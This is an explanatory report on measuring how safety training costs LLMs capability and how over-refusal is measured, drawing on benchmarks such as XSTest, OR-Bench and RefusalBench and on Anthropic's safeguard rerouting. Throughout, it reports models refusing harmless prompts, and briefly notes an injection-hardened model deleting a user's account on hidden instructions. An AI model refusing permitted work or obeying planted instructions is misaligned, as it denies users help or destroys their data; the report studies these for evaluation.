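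The information that distinguishes one country from another also appeared to be reversed in the later layers of several models, which is some sign of lasting damage. The researchers did not examine a base model in this way, so they can't say that safety training caused the reversal. They think training probably both blocks answers and alters some of the information behind them, and that blocking has the larger effect on sensitive questions.

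The test is the biggest limitation for measuring capability. It scores agreement with an opinion survey, which is a lenient standard. Where a country's average falls in the middle of the scale, even the worst possible rating has an accuracy of 0.5. Choosing a rating also takes only one step, so safety training could leave these answers intact and still make the model worse at long calculations.

### When attempted answers get worse

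Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples from each of two datasets, in separate runs. Each SafeChain example contains long reasoning about a harmful request, followed by a refusal. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

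| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of the three | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 87.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 48.8 | 35.4 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The average loss was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal left the model worse than the ordinary assistant model its developers had started from. The SafeChain loss is less certain, because almost half of it comes from a 10-point fall on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to three problems. The DirectRefusal loss is clear, because accuracy fell by 42.8 points on MATH500. Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal, and 1 and 8 points with SafeChain.

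Huang and colleagues do not say how many of the lost answers were refusals. A model trained on 1,000 refusals and no ordinary examples might well refuse to solve an equation, or it might have learned to stop thinking after one sentence. The refusal-only assumption would hold only in the first case. One example in the paper is clearly of the second kind. Asked about a Spanish swear word, the original model reasoned its way to the right one, while the SafeChain model reasoned more briefly and concluded that no such word existed.

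Better evidence of damaged reasoning comes from models trained to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews experiments in which such models cut their reasoning short on harmless tasks even when they did not refuse.

Their review also shows why refusals are hard to count in agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The specially trained models failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% before that training. If a model wrongly refuses a step midway, the surrounding software tries again, the same words trigger another refusal, and the task times out. Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%. An evaluator would probably record such a task as a failure rather than a refusal, which would make both the refusal rate and the upper end of the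 refusal-only range too low.

Some evidence for the assumption comes from weakening refusals in finished models. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé adjusted the internal activity of four models with up to 8 billion parameters to make them refuse fewer harmless requests. With one method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from answering 68% of these requests to answering 100%. The model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, each changed by about 1 point. With four of the five methods, changes on these tests were usually 5 points or less, but the fifth lowered one model's MMLU score by 29 points.

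If the mechanism behind refusals also made ordinary answers worse, weakening it should have raised those scores noticeably. But these adjustments don't change the weights, so any damage from safety training elsewhere in the model would remain.

### Training that loses less

Huang and colleagues added safety data in a final training stage that contained nothing else. By contrast, removing the safety data from the large *Tulu 3* mixture barely changed most skills, which suggests that safety examples do far less harm when a model learns them together with other data. Several newer methods try to limit the harm without using a mixture.

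Sun and colleagues altered the training steps. Each step normally moves the model's weights in the direction that most improves its behavior on safety examples. They calculated which directions matter for a few hundred general examples and removed the part of every safety step that lay along those directions. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9 without this correction and to 64.0 with it.

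The correction did not protect the model's MMLU score, which fell from 73.5 to 72.1 without it and to 70.6 with it. The general examples covered helpfulness and truthfulness, and the researchers found that the choice of examples affects which abilities the model keeps. They started with an assistant that had already been through its developer's later training, so their figures measure the capability lost to additional safety training.

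Refusals can be counted as wrong answers in a test score. Low-rank adaptation, one of the comparison methods, restricts training to a small set of possible changes to the weights. It lowered a Llama model's score on GPQA from 22.9 to 10.3. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. A score of 10.3 means the model often failed to choose any valid option, and some of those failures may have been refusals.

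Other researchers report smaller losses. Young summarizes null-space policy optimization, which also keeps safety-training steps away from directions that matter for general ability. The method lowered performance by less than 1% on most tests and by up to 2.67% in mathematics and coding. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

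A developer can also move some of the safety work into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well. Base models chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios without these documents and 9% with them. All the models then had the same later training. The average score on seven capability tests was 49% without the documents and 45–47% with them, depending on when in pretraining the researchers added them. Individual tests varied more. The model that saw the documents throughout pretraining scored 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 85% for the model without them, while both scored 62% on instruction following. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so some of these differences may be chance.

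This loss would not appear in the capability cost as defined here, because the comparison model has the same pretraining as the deployed model. A company that moved safety work from later training into pretraining could report a lower capability cost even if its model had lost just as much capability overall.

These results vary so much that it is hard to estimate one model's loss from another's, particularly when the safety data are secret. Changing only the dataset increased the loss in s1.1-32B from 7 points to 31.

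### Can safety training help?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online forum essay, argues that alignment can make a model more capable. It points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that every leading company uses reinforcement learning from human feedback partly because it improves performance. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training improved large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

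A commenter replied that a model trained only for helpfulness would be a fairer comparison, and doubted that leaving out harmlessness training would reduce capability. The commenter is right about the comparison, because most of GPT-4's gain over its base model could come from learning to be an assistant.

Experiments that add only safety data give little evidence that safety training improves capability. SafeChain reported better reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues trained on part of the SafeChain dataset and found losses on all three of their tests. In the work by Sun and colleagues, safety training raised a Llama model's GPQA score from 22.9 to 26.9, but both scores are close to chance. A small gain on some tests remains possible, but none of these experiments suggests a gain of tens of points, which the range without assumptions allows.

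Some definitions of the tax make a gain impossible to report. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, defines the tax as the fall in reasoning score and counts any rise as zero. A review that averaged these taxes would find a positive average tax even if half the models had improved.

### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 100 questions both before and after safety training. It may have answered the same 80 questions correctly each time, or it may have lost 5 of them and gained 5 others. The capability cost is zero in both cases, but in the second, safety training made the model fail 5 questions it used to answer correctly, and someone who needed one of those answers is worse off.

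In the second case, the assumption that safety training never corrects an answer is false, but the range of 0 to 20 points still contains the true cost because training corrects no more answers than it spoils. The refusal-only assumption can also be false without affecting the estimate of the average cost. If the model attempted all ten of the changed questions, the gains and losses cancel out and only refusals affect the average. An evaluator estimating the average cost therefore needs to assume only that gains and losses among attempted answers balance. This is more plausible than assuming that no attempted answer changed, though the reasoning results contradict even this weaker assumption.

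Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted such changes question by question, reasoning that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They compared almost 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, on 12 public benchmarks.

Lucky guesses complicate the count. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will appear to lose 25% of the answers and gain another 25%, although neither knows anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many changes guessing would produce and subtract them. If wrong answers come from guessing evenly among k options, the expected share of losses due to chance is

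(1 − score before) / (k − 1) × (1 − score after)

For the invented model, with four options per question, this is 0.2 / 3 × 0.2, or 1.3%, so about 3.7 of the 5 points lost would be real. The correction assumes that the two models' guesses are independent. It also leaves out changes caused by randomness in a model's output, which researchers could count by running the same model twice.

After the correction, instruction tuning still produced both losses and gains. The losses were low to moderate and largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the gains were largest in mathematics. Larger models lost less. These counts cover everything a model learns at a given stage, so they don't isolate the effect of safety data. Running the same count on two versions of Tulu 3, one trained with the safety data and one without, would come much closer to isolating it.

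Li and Zhao make a different claim. They call safety training "non-monotone", meaning that more of it can make a model less safe. In one experiment, hidden instructions told a model to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test. The original model refused, while the model trained to resist attacks deleted the account in 78% of such cases. At least for harmful requests, this contradicts the assumption that safety training never removes a refusal, which is needed to calculate the exact share of refusals attributable to safety training. It doesn't contradict the assumption that safety training never improves capability.

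### Why the loss differs by task

Young has proposed a geometric explanation for why the same safety training costs more on some tasks than on others. As a model processes text, its internal state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, and that safety training can shift the point by at most some distance B. If it shifts the point by B straight along the safety direction, a capability at an angle α to that direction changes by

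B × cos α

The capability does not change at 90 degrees, falls by half of B at 120 degrees, and rises by half of B at 60 degrees. Training that moves only at right angles to the capability leaves it unchanged and achieves sin α of the full safety gain, which is about 87% at either 60 or 120 degrees. The methods that remove part of each safety step aim for this result.

Young calls cos² α the tax rate for a task. Because the cosine is squared, the rate is 0.25 whether α is 60 or 120 degrees, so it measures how closely safety and a capability are connected, but not whether safety training helps or hurts that capability.

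On this account, safety training would harm reasoning more than other abilities if reasoning's direction lies closer to the line along which the training moves the model. Young notes that several published results fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, since other theories would fit them too. At least one result fits badly. Young calculates that, if capabilities are spread evenly over all directions, low-rank adaptation should disturb each one by only about 0.2% in a typical model. But when Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation in two stages of safety training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 29.4, so capabilities are probably not spread so evenly.

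The theory also predicts how the tax rate changes with model size. Some capabilities overlap with safety because their content is related, and that overlap remains in a larger model. Others overlap with it only because the model has to fit so much into a limited number of dimensions. This second kind of overlap adds to the tax rate roughly the number of such capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that is 0.024 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 with 16,384. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, this addition doesn't shrink.

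None of this can be calculated from a model's answers, because measuring the angles requires knowing the model's internal states and how each test score responds to small changes in them. Young also defines the angles for the model before safety training, so the final weights of a commercial model would not be enough. Even with the right model, converting an angle into a loss in points would require knowing how far training had moved the model and how that movement affects scores.

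### Which assumptions survive

The experiments that add only safety data mostly support the assumption that safety training does not raise the average score. The exceptions are few and small, so a lower limit on the capability cost of zero, or a few points below it, is reasonable for tests of reasoning and instruction following. The stricter assumption that safety training never corrects a wrong answer has little support, but the average cost does not depend on it.

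The refusal-only assumption is plausible for short questions answerable in one step, particularly on the subjects that safety training targets. Most of the support comes from one study of 29 sensitive questions, though the experiments that weakened refusals are also consistent with the assumption. An evaluator should not rely on it for long reasoning, detailed instructions or tasks with many steps. The assumption that refused questions are no easier than the others looks wrong for sensitive survey questions, and it was not tested in these experiments for subjects such as biology or computer security.

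How far the results apply to frontier models is much less clear. Most of the experiments trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on examples or preferences, whereas leading companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to reinforcement learning. Damage to ability may well shrink with model size, since Harmon and colleagues found smaller losses in larger models. But across 17 models, Zahraei and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and how much more often it refused sensitive questions. Within the Olmo 3 family, the difference in refusal rate was 9.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 25.3 for the larger one.

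An evaluator can't take an assumption for granted once it has clearly failed in one small model, but experiments on small models can't establish that it holds for a frontier model trained in a different way. For such a model on long programming tasks, the defensible range for the capability lost to safety training therefore runs from about zero to 1 − p, even if the model hardly ever refuses.

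## Over-refusal as measured on deployed models

An over-refusal test needs a set of harmless prompts, a rule for what counts as a refusal, and a human or machine judge to apply the rule to each reply. Testers use harmless prompts that look harmful, because models refuse very few everyday prompts picked at random.

### How the tests began

The method goes back to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 hand-written harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmful meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask about violence in a video game or the private details of a fictional character. *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful counterparts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would look perfect. These change the harmless prompts as little as possible. For example, a question about how to "kill a Python process"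 (stop a computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

Two people labeled each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even if the answer was wrong. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

Later models do so well on the XSTest prompts that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the test as saturated.

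*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger and harder test written by language models. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each request as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe, and about 80,000 prompts made it into the test. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. The test also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

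### Results in 2026

Anthropic now reports far lower rates, though on its own set of sensitive but acceptable prompts.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All four models refused more often on the website, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message). The refusal rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the website are too close to rank because their margins of error overlap.

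The newest large comparison is the Safety Index, which dates from December 1, 2026 and covers 56 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index includes a version of OR-Bench and combines two rates: how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more. Readers can't work out the over-refusal rate from the combined score alone. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refuses 90% and answers 90% would also score 90, although the first model refuses twice as many harmless requests.

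Over-refusal rates can be much higher in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* tests models on biological research with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe similar tasks at different levels of biological risk. Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

The same model can have refusal rates near zero and near 100% in different tests. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.01% for Fable 5 through its API. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic tested the model without its production filters, while Vals AI tested the product as sold on the two subjects that the filters restrict most.

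### Who decides what is harmless

OR-Bench counted a prompt as harmless if a majority of its panel (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) judged it so. A model without safety moderation then answered the rejected prompts, and OR-Bench included those whose answers the panel judged safe. Cui and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus as a voter but left it out because it was overly conservative and agreed less with the other models. A stricter panel would probably have rejected some of the prompts in the test, which would have lowered the over-refusal rates of models that refuse them.

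The panel also made mistakes, passing 16% of harmful prompts and rejecting 4% of harmless ones when compared with expert labels. If 100 of every 1,000 candidate prompts were harmful, the panel would keep 16 of them and 864 of the 900 harmless ones, so 1.8% of the finished test would be harmful. A model that refused only those harmful prompts would be right every time but would still have a measured over-refusal rate of 1.8%. Cui and colleagues put the initial share of harmful prompts below 10%, so the actual share in the finished test should be somewhat lower than 1.8%.

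The problem may well be worse in the hard subset. Models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so choosing prompts that several models refused also tends to select the harmful prompts that the panel missed. If 1.8% of the full set were harmful, it would contain about 1,400 harmful prompts, more than the whole hard subset.

The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the standard easier to defend, but a model could refuse every harmless question about political persuasion without affecting its score.

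### Which prompts are in the test

The over-refusal rate depends on how many prompts of each type the test contains, even when everyone agrees that every prompt is harmless. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Without that type, its refusal rate falls from 6.4% to 1.3%. On that type alone, GPT-4 refused 52% of prompts and Llama 2 refused 44%. GPT-4 would appear more restrictive on a test made up of such questions, although Llama 2 refused about six times as many prompts overall.

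Newer models' refusal rates on harmless prompts also vary by subject. Anthropic reports on its website that Sonnet 5 refused 1.35% of harmless prompts about child safety and 0.31% of those about disordered eating. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in a coding test related to cybersecurity.

None of these rates measures how often a model refuses ordinary users. If 2% of a company's requests resemble the test prompts and the model refuses 10% of those, it over-refuses 0.2% of the company's requests, assuming it answers all the other harmless ones. To calculate this for a real company, an evaluator would need the mix of its requests, which test prompts do not provide. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an industry group's test of harmful answers, has the same limitation because it uses artificial prompts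 rather than recorded ones. Its description lists the choice of prompts among the sources of "substantial uncertainty".

### Answers that are partly refusals

When asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues call this a partial refusal. Counting partial refusals raises Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 38% to 59.6%. The airport reply withheld very little useful help, but other partial refusals might omit a step the user needs.

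Anthropic counts a prompt as refused when the model declines to engage with it, so a reply that helps with half of a request may not count. RefusalBench counts both direct and indirect refusals, but a yes-or-no label still misses some caution. On prompts about research that could also serve a weapons program, nine of 18 leading models had a pattern of hedging and then giving some help.

A reply that asks for more information is another borderline case. Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or missing details. A good assistant would respond to many of these prompts by asking what the user means. Gupta therefore sorted replies into nine categories, which distinguish refusals that end the exchange from those that ask for clarification. A simpler rule might count both as over-refusal.

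### Errors by the judge

Having people label tens of thousands of replies is too slow and expensive, so Cui and colleagues searched for typical refusal phrases in replies to the full OR-Bench set and used GPT-4 as the judge for the hard subset. On samples of replies from two models, the two methods' results differed by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for the other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page uses a fixed list of refusal phrases to score 26 models on 150 harmless prompts each. Two scores labeled OR-Bench may therefore come from different prompts and different judges. Phrase matching could also misclassify Llama 2's reply about the airport as a refusal.

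Human judges also disagree sometimes. Before discussing their labels, the two XSTest readers disagreed on 1.6% to 6.2% of replies, depending on the model. Some of those disagreements concerned harmful prompts or the line between full and partial refusal, but even the lowest figure is higher than every rate in Anthropic's table.

An evaluator who knows how often the judge makes mistakes can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers. The observed refusal rate contains the refusals the judge caught plus the answers it mislabeled:

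observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use when an imperfect test screens a population for a disease:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 40 of 1,000 replies to harmless prompts as refusals, so the observed rate is 4%. If its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%, the true rate is

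(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.88 = 2.3%

About 20 of the 40 responses the judge labels as refusals are real refusals. The judge mislabels just 2% of real answers, but real answers are so common that these errors make up about half of the refusals it reports. The estimate of the true rate therefore depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. If sensitivity were 80%, the estimate would rise only to 2.6%. If specificity were 97%, it would fall by half, to 1.1%.

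In practice, the evaluator has to estimate specificity from a sample. Suppose people check 300 real answers and find that the judge labeled 6 of them as refusals. The estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 95.7% to 99.1%. If specificity is 99.1%, the true refusal rate is 3.5%. If it is 96%, the judge's mistakes account for all 40 labels and the true rate is zero. Checking 300 answers by hand therefore narrows the true rate only to between 0 and 3.5%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity or the choice of prompts. Unlike the ranges for capability cost, this range shrinks as people check more answers.

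The sample must also come from similar prompts and replies, since a judge may do well on blunt refusals and badly on polite ones. And the evaluator has to check the right group of replies, which for specificity means replies that aren't refusals. In the survey experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, 27% of the refusal labels were wrong, but that share depends on how common refusals are, so it can't replace specificity in the formula.

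A very low observed refusal rate limits how many answers the judge can have mislabeled as refusals. If it labels 0.34% of replies as refusals, it can't have mislabeled more than about 0.34% of the answers. An observed rate of zero means the judge mislabeled no answers in the sample, but it is evidence of few refusals only if the judge can recognize them. Anthropic found refusals on its website, so if it used the same judge there, that judge evidently catches at least some.

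### Which system answered

In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which indicates safety policy. One would expect this if the refusals came from a few standard templates in the company's interface rather than from the model's reasoning about each prompt. The uniformity also makes the results a poor guide to what the model itself would have done, especially where classifiers reroute requests before the model can answer.

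The Safety Index tests commercial models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This suits its purpose of simulating what a motivated user could get from each model. But a commercial model's refusal rate may include refusals by filters as well as by the model itself, so differences between commercial and open models can't be attributed to training alone.

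The model's name also doesn't identify which system answered. In June 2026, a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini model name through two routes in the same week. Graders found harmful answers to 57% of the requests on one route and 12% on the other. Because the requests were harmful, the gap doesn't directly measure over-refusal, but an over-refusal test could have the same problem. Evaluators should therefore record the route and date as well as the name.

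Repeating a few well-chosen prompts can help reveal when the model behind an interface has changed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 192 models using a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates test-takers. The paper found that this method can detect such a change. For several safety tests, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to recover its score, so regular checks need not be long.

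### What comes before the prompt

Röttger and colleagues also tested Llama 2 without Meta's system prompt. Full refusals of harmless prompts fell from 38% to 14%, though the weights were the same. Adding a protective system prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. An evaluator who compared Llama 2 with its system prompt to Mistral without one would find a gap of 37.2 percentage points, but the gap is only 13.2 points when neither model has a system prompt.

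A few added words can also make models more likely to refuse a harmless task. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* tested models on rewriting 100 harmful questions as safe ones. Some leading models refused more often when the request included the phrase "for AI safety research".

Earlier turns of a conversation can have a larger effect. In Gupta's first analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a run of refusals on ambiguous prompts, but the other three models did not. The prompts had been sent in a single thread. When Gupta gave each prompt its own session and repeated the test three times, the run disappeared. The original result therefore came from the set-up rather than a stable property of the model, possibly because each refusal stayed in the conversation and made the next more likely.

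Whether prompts share a conversation also affects the margin of error. A hundred prompts run in separate sessions give a hundred separate observations. If they share one conversation, an early refusal could affect all later replies, and a margin of error that treats the replies as independent would be too small.

### Where the refusals come from

Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The researchers conclude that over-refusal is a side effect of being safer in most models. This is compatible with the finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that "refusal strictness" is one of three factors that explain most of the differences between models across eight safety tests.

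But neither result shows that safety training caused the refusals. Mistral's protective system prompt made the model refuse more harmless prompts and comply less with harmful ones. A comparison of models with and without such prompts would find the same correlation, even if their training had not changed. RefusalBench also shows that the two kinds of refusal don't have to rise together, since the nine models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous prompts differ by up to 88 points in how often they refuse harmless ones.

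An over-refusal test can measure how often a particular system refused a particular set of prompts under a stated rule, subject to the accuracy of its judge. That rate is only an upper bound on refusals caused by safety training, because system prompts, filters and the judge's mistakes can also contribute to it.

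## Comparing versions and wordings that differ only in safeguards

Outsiders can't remove a model's safety training, but they can often change how strongly its safeguards act. They can reword a harmless question to sound more alarming, or test two versions of a product built on the same trained model. Either method gives them a second set of scores, but what they can learn from it depends on what else differs between the wordings or versions.

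### Instruments and overlapping ranges

Economists call something an "instrument" if it shifts which treatment people get and affects the outcome only through that treatment. The second requirement is called the exclusion condition.

Suppose two hospitals have similar patients but prescribe a drug at different rates. The first gives it to 80 patients out of 100, and 60 of those recover. Nobody knows how the other 20 would have done on the drug, so if everyone took it, between 60% and 80% would recover. The second hospital gives it to 70 out of 100, and 45 recover, so its range is 45% to 75%. If the patients are alike, both ranges contain the same recovery rate, so it must lie between 60% and 75%. Molinari calls these limits intersection bounds.

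The ranges may also not overlap. If the second hospital had given the drug to 75 patients and only 30 had recovered, its range would be 30% to 55%, which lies entirely below 60% to 80%. The two groups of patients could not be alike, so the data would have refuted the exclusion condition.

This works because both hospitals gave the drug to some patients. With a commercial model, an outsider never sees the model without safety training, whatever the wording or product version. Each wording or version therefore gives a range of 0 to 100% for the comparison model's score. These ranges overlap from 0 to 100% too, so the instrument alone doesn't narrow the range of possible scores.

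The exclusion condition is useful when combined with monotonicity, here the weak assumption that safety training does not raise the average score. Under that assumption, the comparison model scores at least as high as the deployed model on every wording. Under the exclusion condition, the comparison model's score is the same on every wording, so it must be at least as high as the deployed model's highest score on any wording.

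### The same question in alarming words

A tester could write every test question twice, once in neutral language and once in violent language. For example, "Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit?" might become "Which enzyme does aspirin attack and disable?" The answer is the same, but a model trained to be cautious about violent language may refuse the second version or answer it badly.

Suppose a model gets 88% of the plain questions right and 79% of the alarming ones. If the wording would make no difference without safety training, the comparison model has the same score on both, somewhere between 88% and 100%. Safety training then lowers the score by 9 to 21 points on the alarming wording and by 0 to 12 points on the plain one. With only the alarming questions, the range under monotonicity would be 0 to 21 points, so adding the plain questions raises the lower bound from 0 to 9.

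Even without assuming monotonicity, we can conclude from these scores that the capability cost is exactly 9 points higher on the alarming wording than on the plain one, because the comparison model's score, whatever it is, cancels out when one cost is subtracted from the other. This follows from the exclusion condition alone, and it holds even if safety training improves the model's answers to plain questions.

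The 9 points apply only to questions worded in this way. If such questions make up 5% of what a company asks, the average loss we can be sure of is only 0.45 points.

Counting refusals can narrow the range further. Suppose the model refuses 2% of the plain questions and 12% of the alarming ones, and assume that safety training lowers scores only by causing refusals. The comparison model's score is then between 88% and 90% based on the plain questions, and between 79% and 91% based on the alarming ones. The ranges overlap from 88% to 90%, so safety training lowers the score on the alarming wording by 9 to 11 points.

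But suppose the model refuses only 5% of the alarming questions. Those questions would then put the comparison model's score between 79% and 84%, which doesn't overlap with 88% to 90%. Either the wording matters even without safety training, or safety training also spoils answers that the model attempts, or both. An evaluator couldn't tell which from the scores.

### Checking that only the safeguards react to the wording

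The exclusion condition can fail when rewording changes the question. "How long must I boil water to make it safe to drink?" and "How long must I boil water to kill everything in it?" have different answers, since some bacterial spores survive boiling. Strange wording may also make a model answer worse even if it has had no safety training.

Filters are another problem, because a filter that reacts to the word "attack" would lower the comparison model's score too. If filters caused 6 of the 9 points, safety training did not cause those 6. The tester can drop both versions of a question whenever either one triggers a filter, but this requires checking the whole transcript. In several of its biology benchmarks, LatchBio found that most of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands.

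Having people answer both wordings would expose changes in meaning. A tester can try words that are equally odd but harmless, such as asking which enzyme aspirin "tickles". If the deployed model's score falls just as far, the oddness probably caused the drop. The most direct check uses an open model that researchers have trained both with and without safety data, as Yoon and colleagues did. If the model trained without safety data does equally well on both wordings, the exclusion condition holds for that model.

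None of this proves that the condition holds for a commercial model's unobserved counterpart, but an evaluator can allow for some failure. If the alarming words could lower the comparison model's score by up to 3 points, the capability loss from safety training on that wording is between 6 and 21 points rather than between 9 and 21.

The lower bound depends on the deployed model's best score, and if a tester tries 20 wordings, the best score is likely to be partly luck. The tester should choose the plain wording in advance, or choose it using one set of questions and measure the scores on another.

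### Two products from one model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, share one trained model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable's filters detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. At launch, the filters sent requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they sent it most requests about biology and chemistry.

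The average loss from this rerouting has a simple form. Let s be the share of requests that go to Opus, M the success rate that Mythos would have on those requests, and O the success rate of Opus. On all other requests Fable and Mythos are the same model, so any difference there cancels out, leaving

average loss = s × (M − O)

On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic (2026) reports 88.0% for Mythos and 84.3% for Fable, with 20.9% of Fable's attempts rerouted to Opus. The loss is 3.7 points, so the gap between Mythos and Opus on the rerouted attempts must be 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points.

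Opus alone scored 82.7%, 5.3 points behind Mythos on the whole test. If Mythos leads by 18 points on the rerouted attempts, it leads by only about 2 on the rest. Outsiders can't run Mythos, so they might use Fable's lead over Opus on the untouched attempts to estimate Mythos's lead on the rerouted ones. Here that would put the loss at 0.209 × 2, or 0.4 points, about a ninth of the actual figure. The error is unsurprising, because Anthropic designed the filters to catch work at which the stronger model is dangerously good.

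If each score comes from 445 independent attempts, the margin of error on the 3.7-point difference is about 4.5 points either way, so the calculated gap of 18 points could be far too high or too low. Opus also had to continue from Fable's unfinished attempts, which may have been harder than starting afresh.

### A small average and a large loss in biology

The average loss can be small even if the loss on each rerouted request is large, because few requests are rerouted. If 4% of all requests go to Opus and the gap is 18 points, the average loss is about 0.7 points. With the same gap, a biologist who has 90% of her requests rerouted would lose about 16 points on average.

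Anthropic's figure for sessions can't be used directly as s, because a session with one flagged request out of 50 counts in full. The 8% that Artificial Analysis found for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, whereas its figure of about 4% for Fable 5.1 was the share of output tokens written by stand-in models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Anthropic's benchmark results vary in the same way. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. Both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from only its compiled form and documentation. The cybersecurity filters block that kind of task, so Anthropic published no Fable score for it. Mythos scored 84–93% and Opus 79–88%, so a Fable user whose tasks all went to Opus would lose about 5 points.

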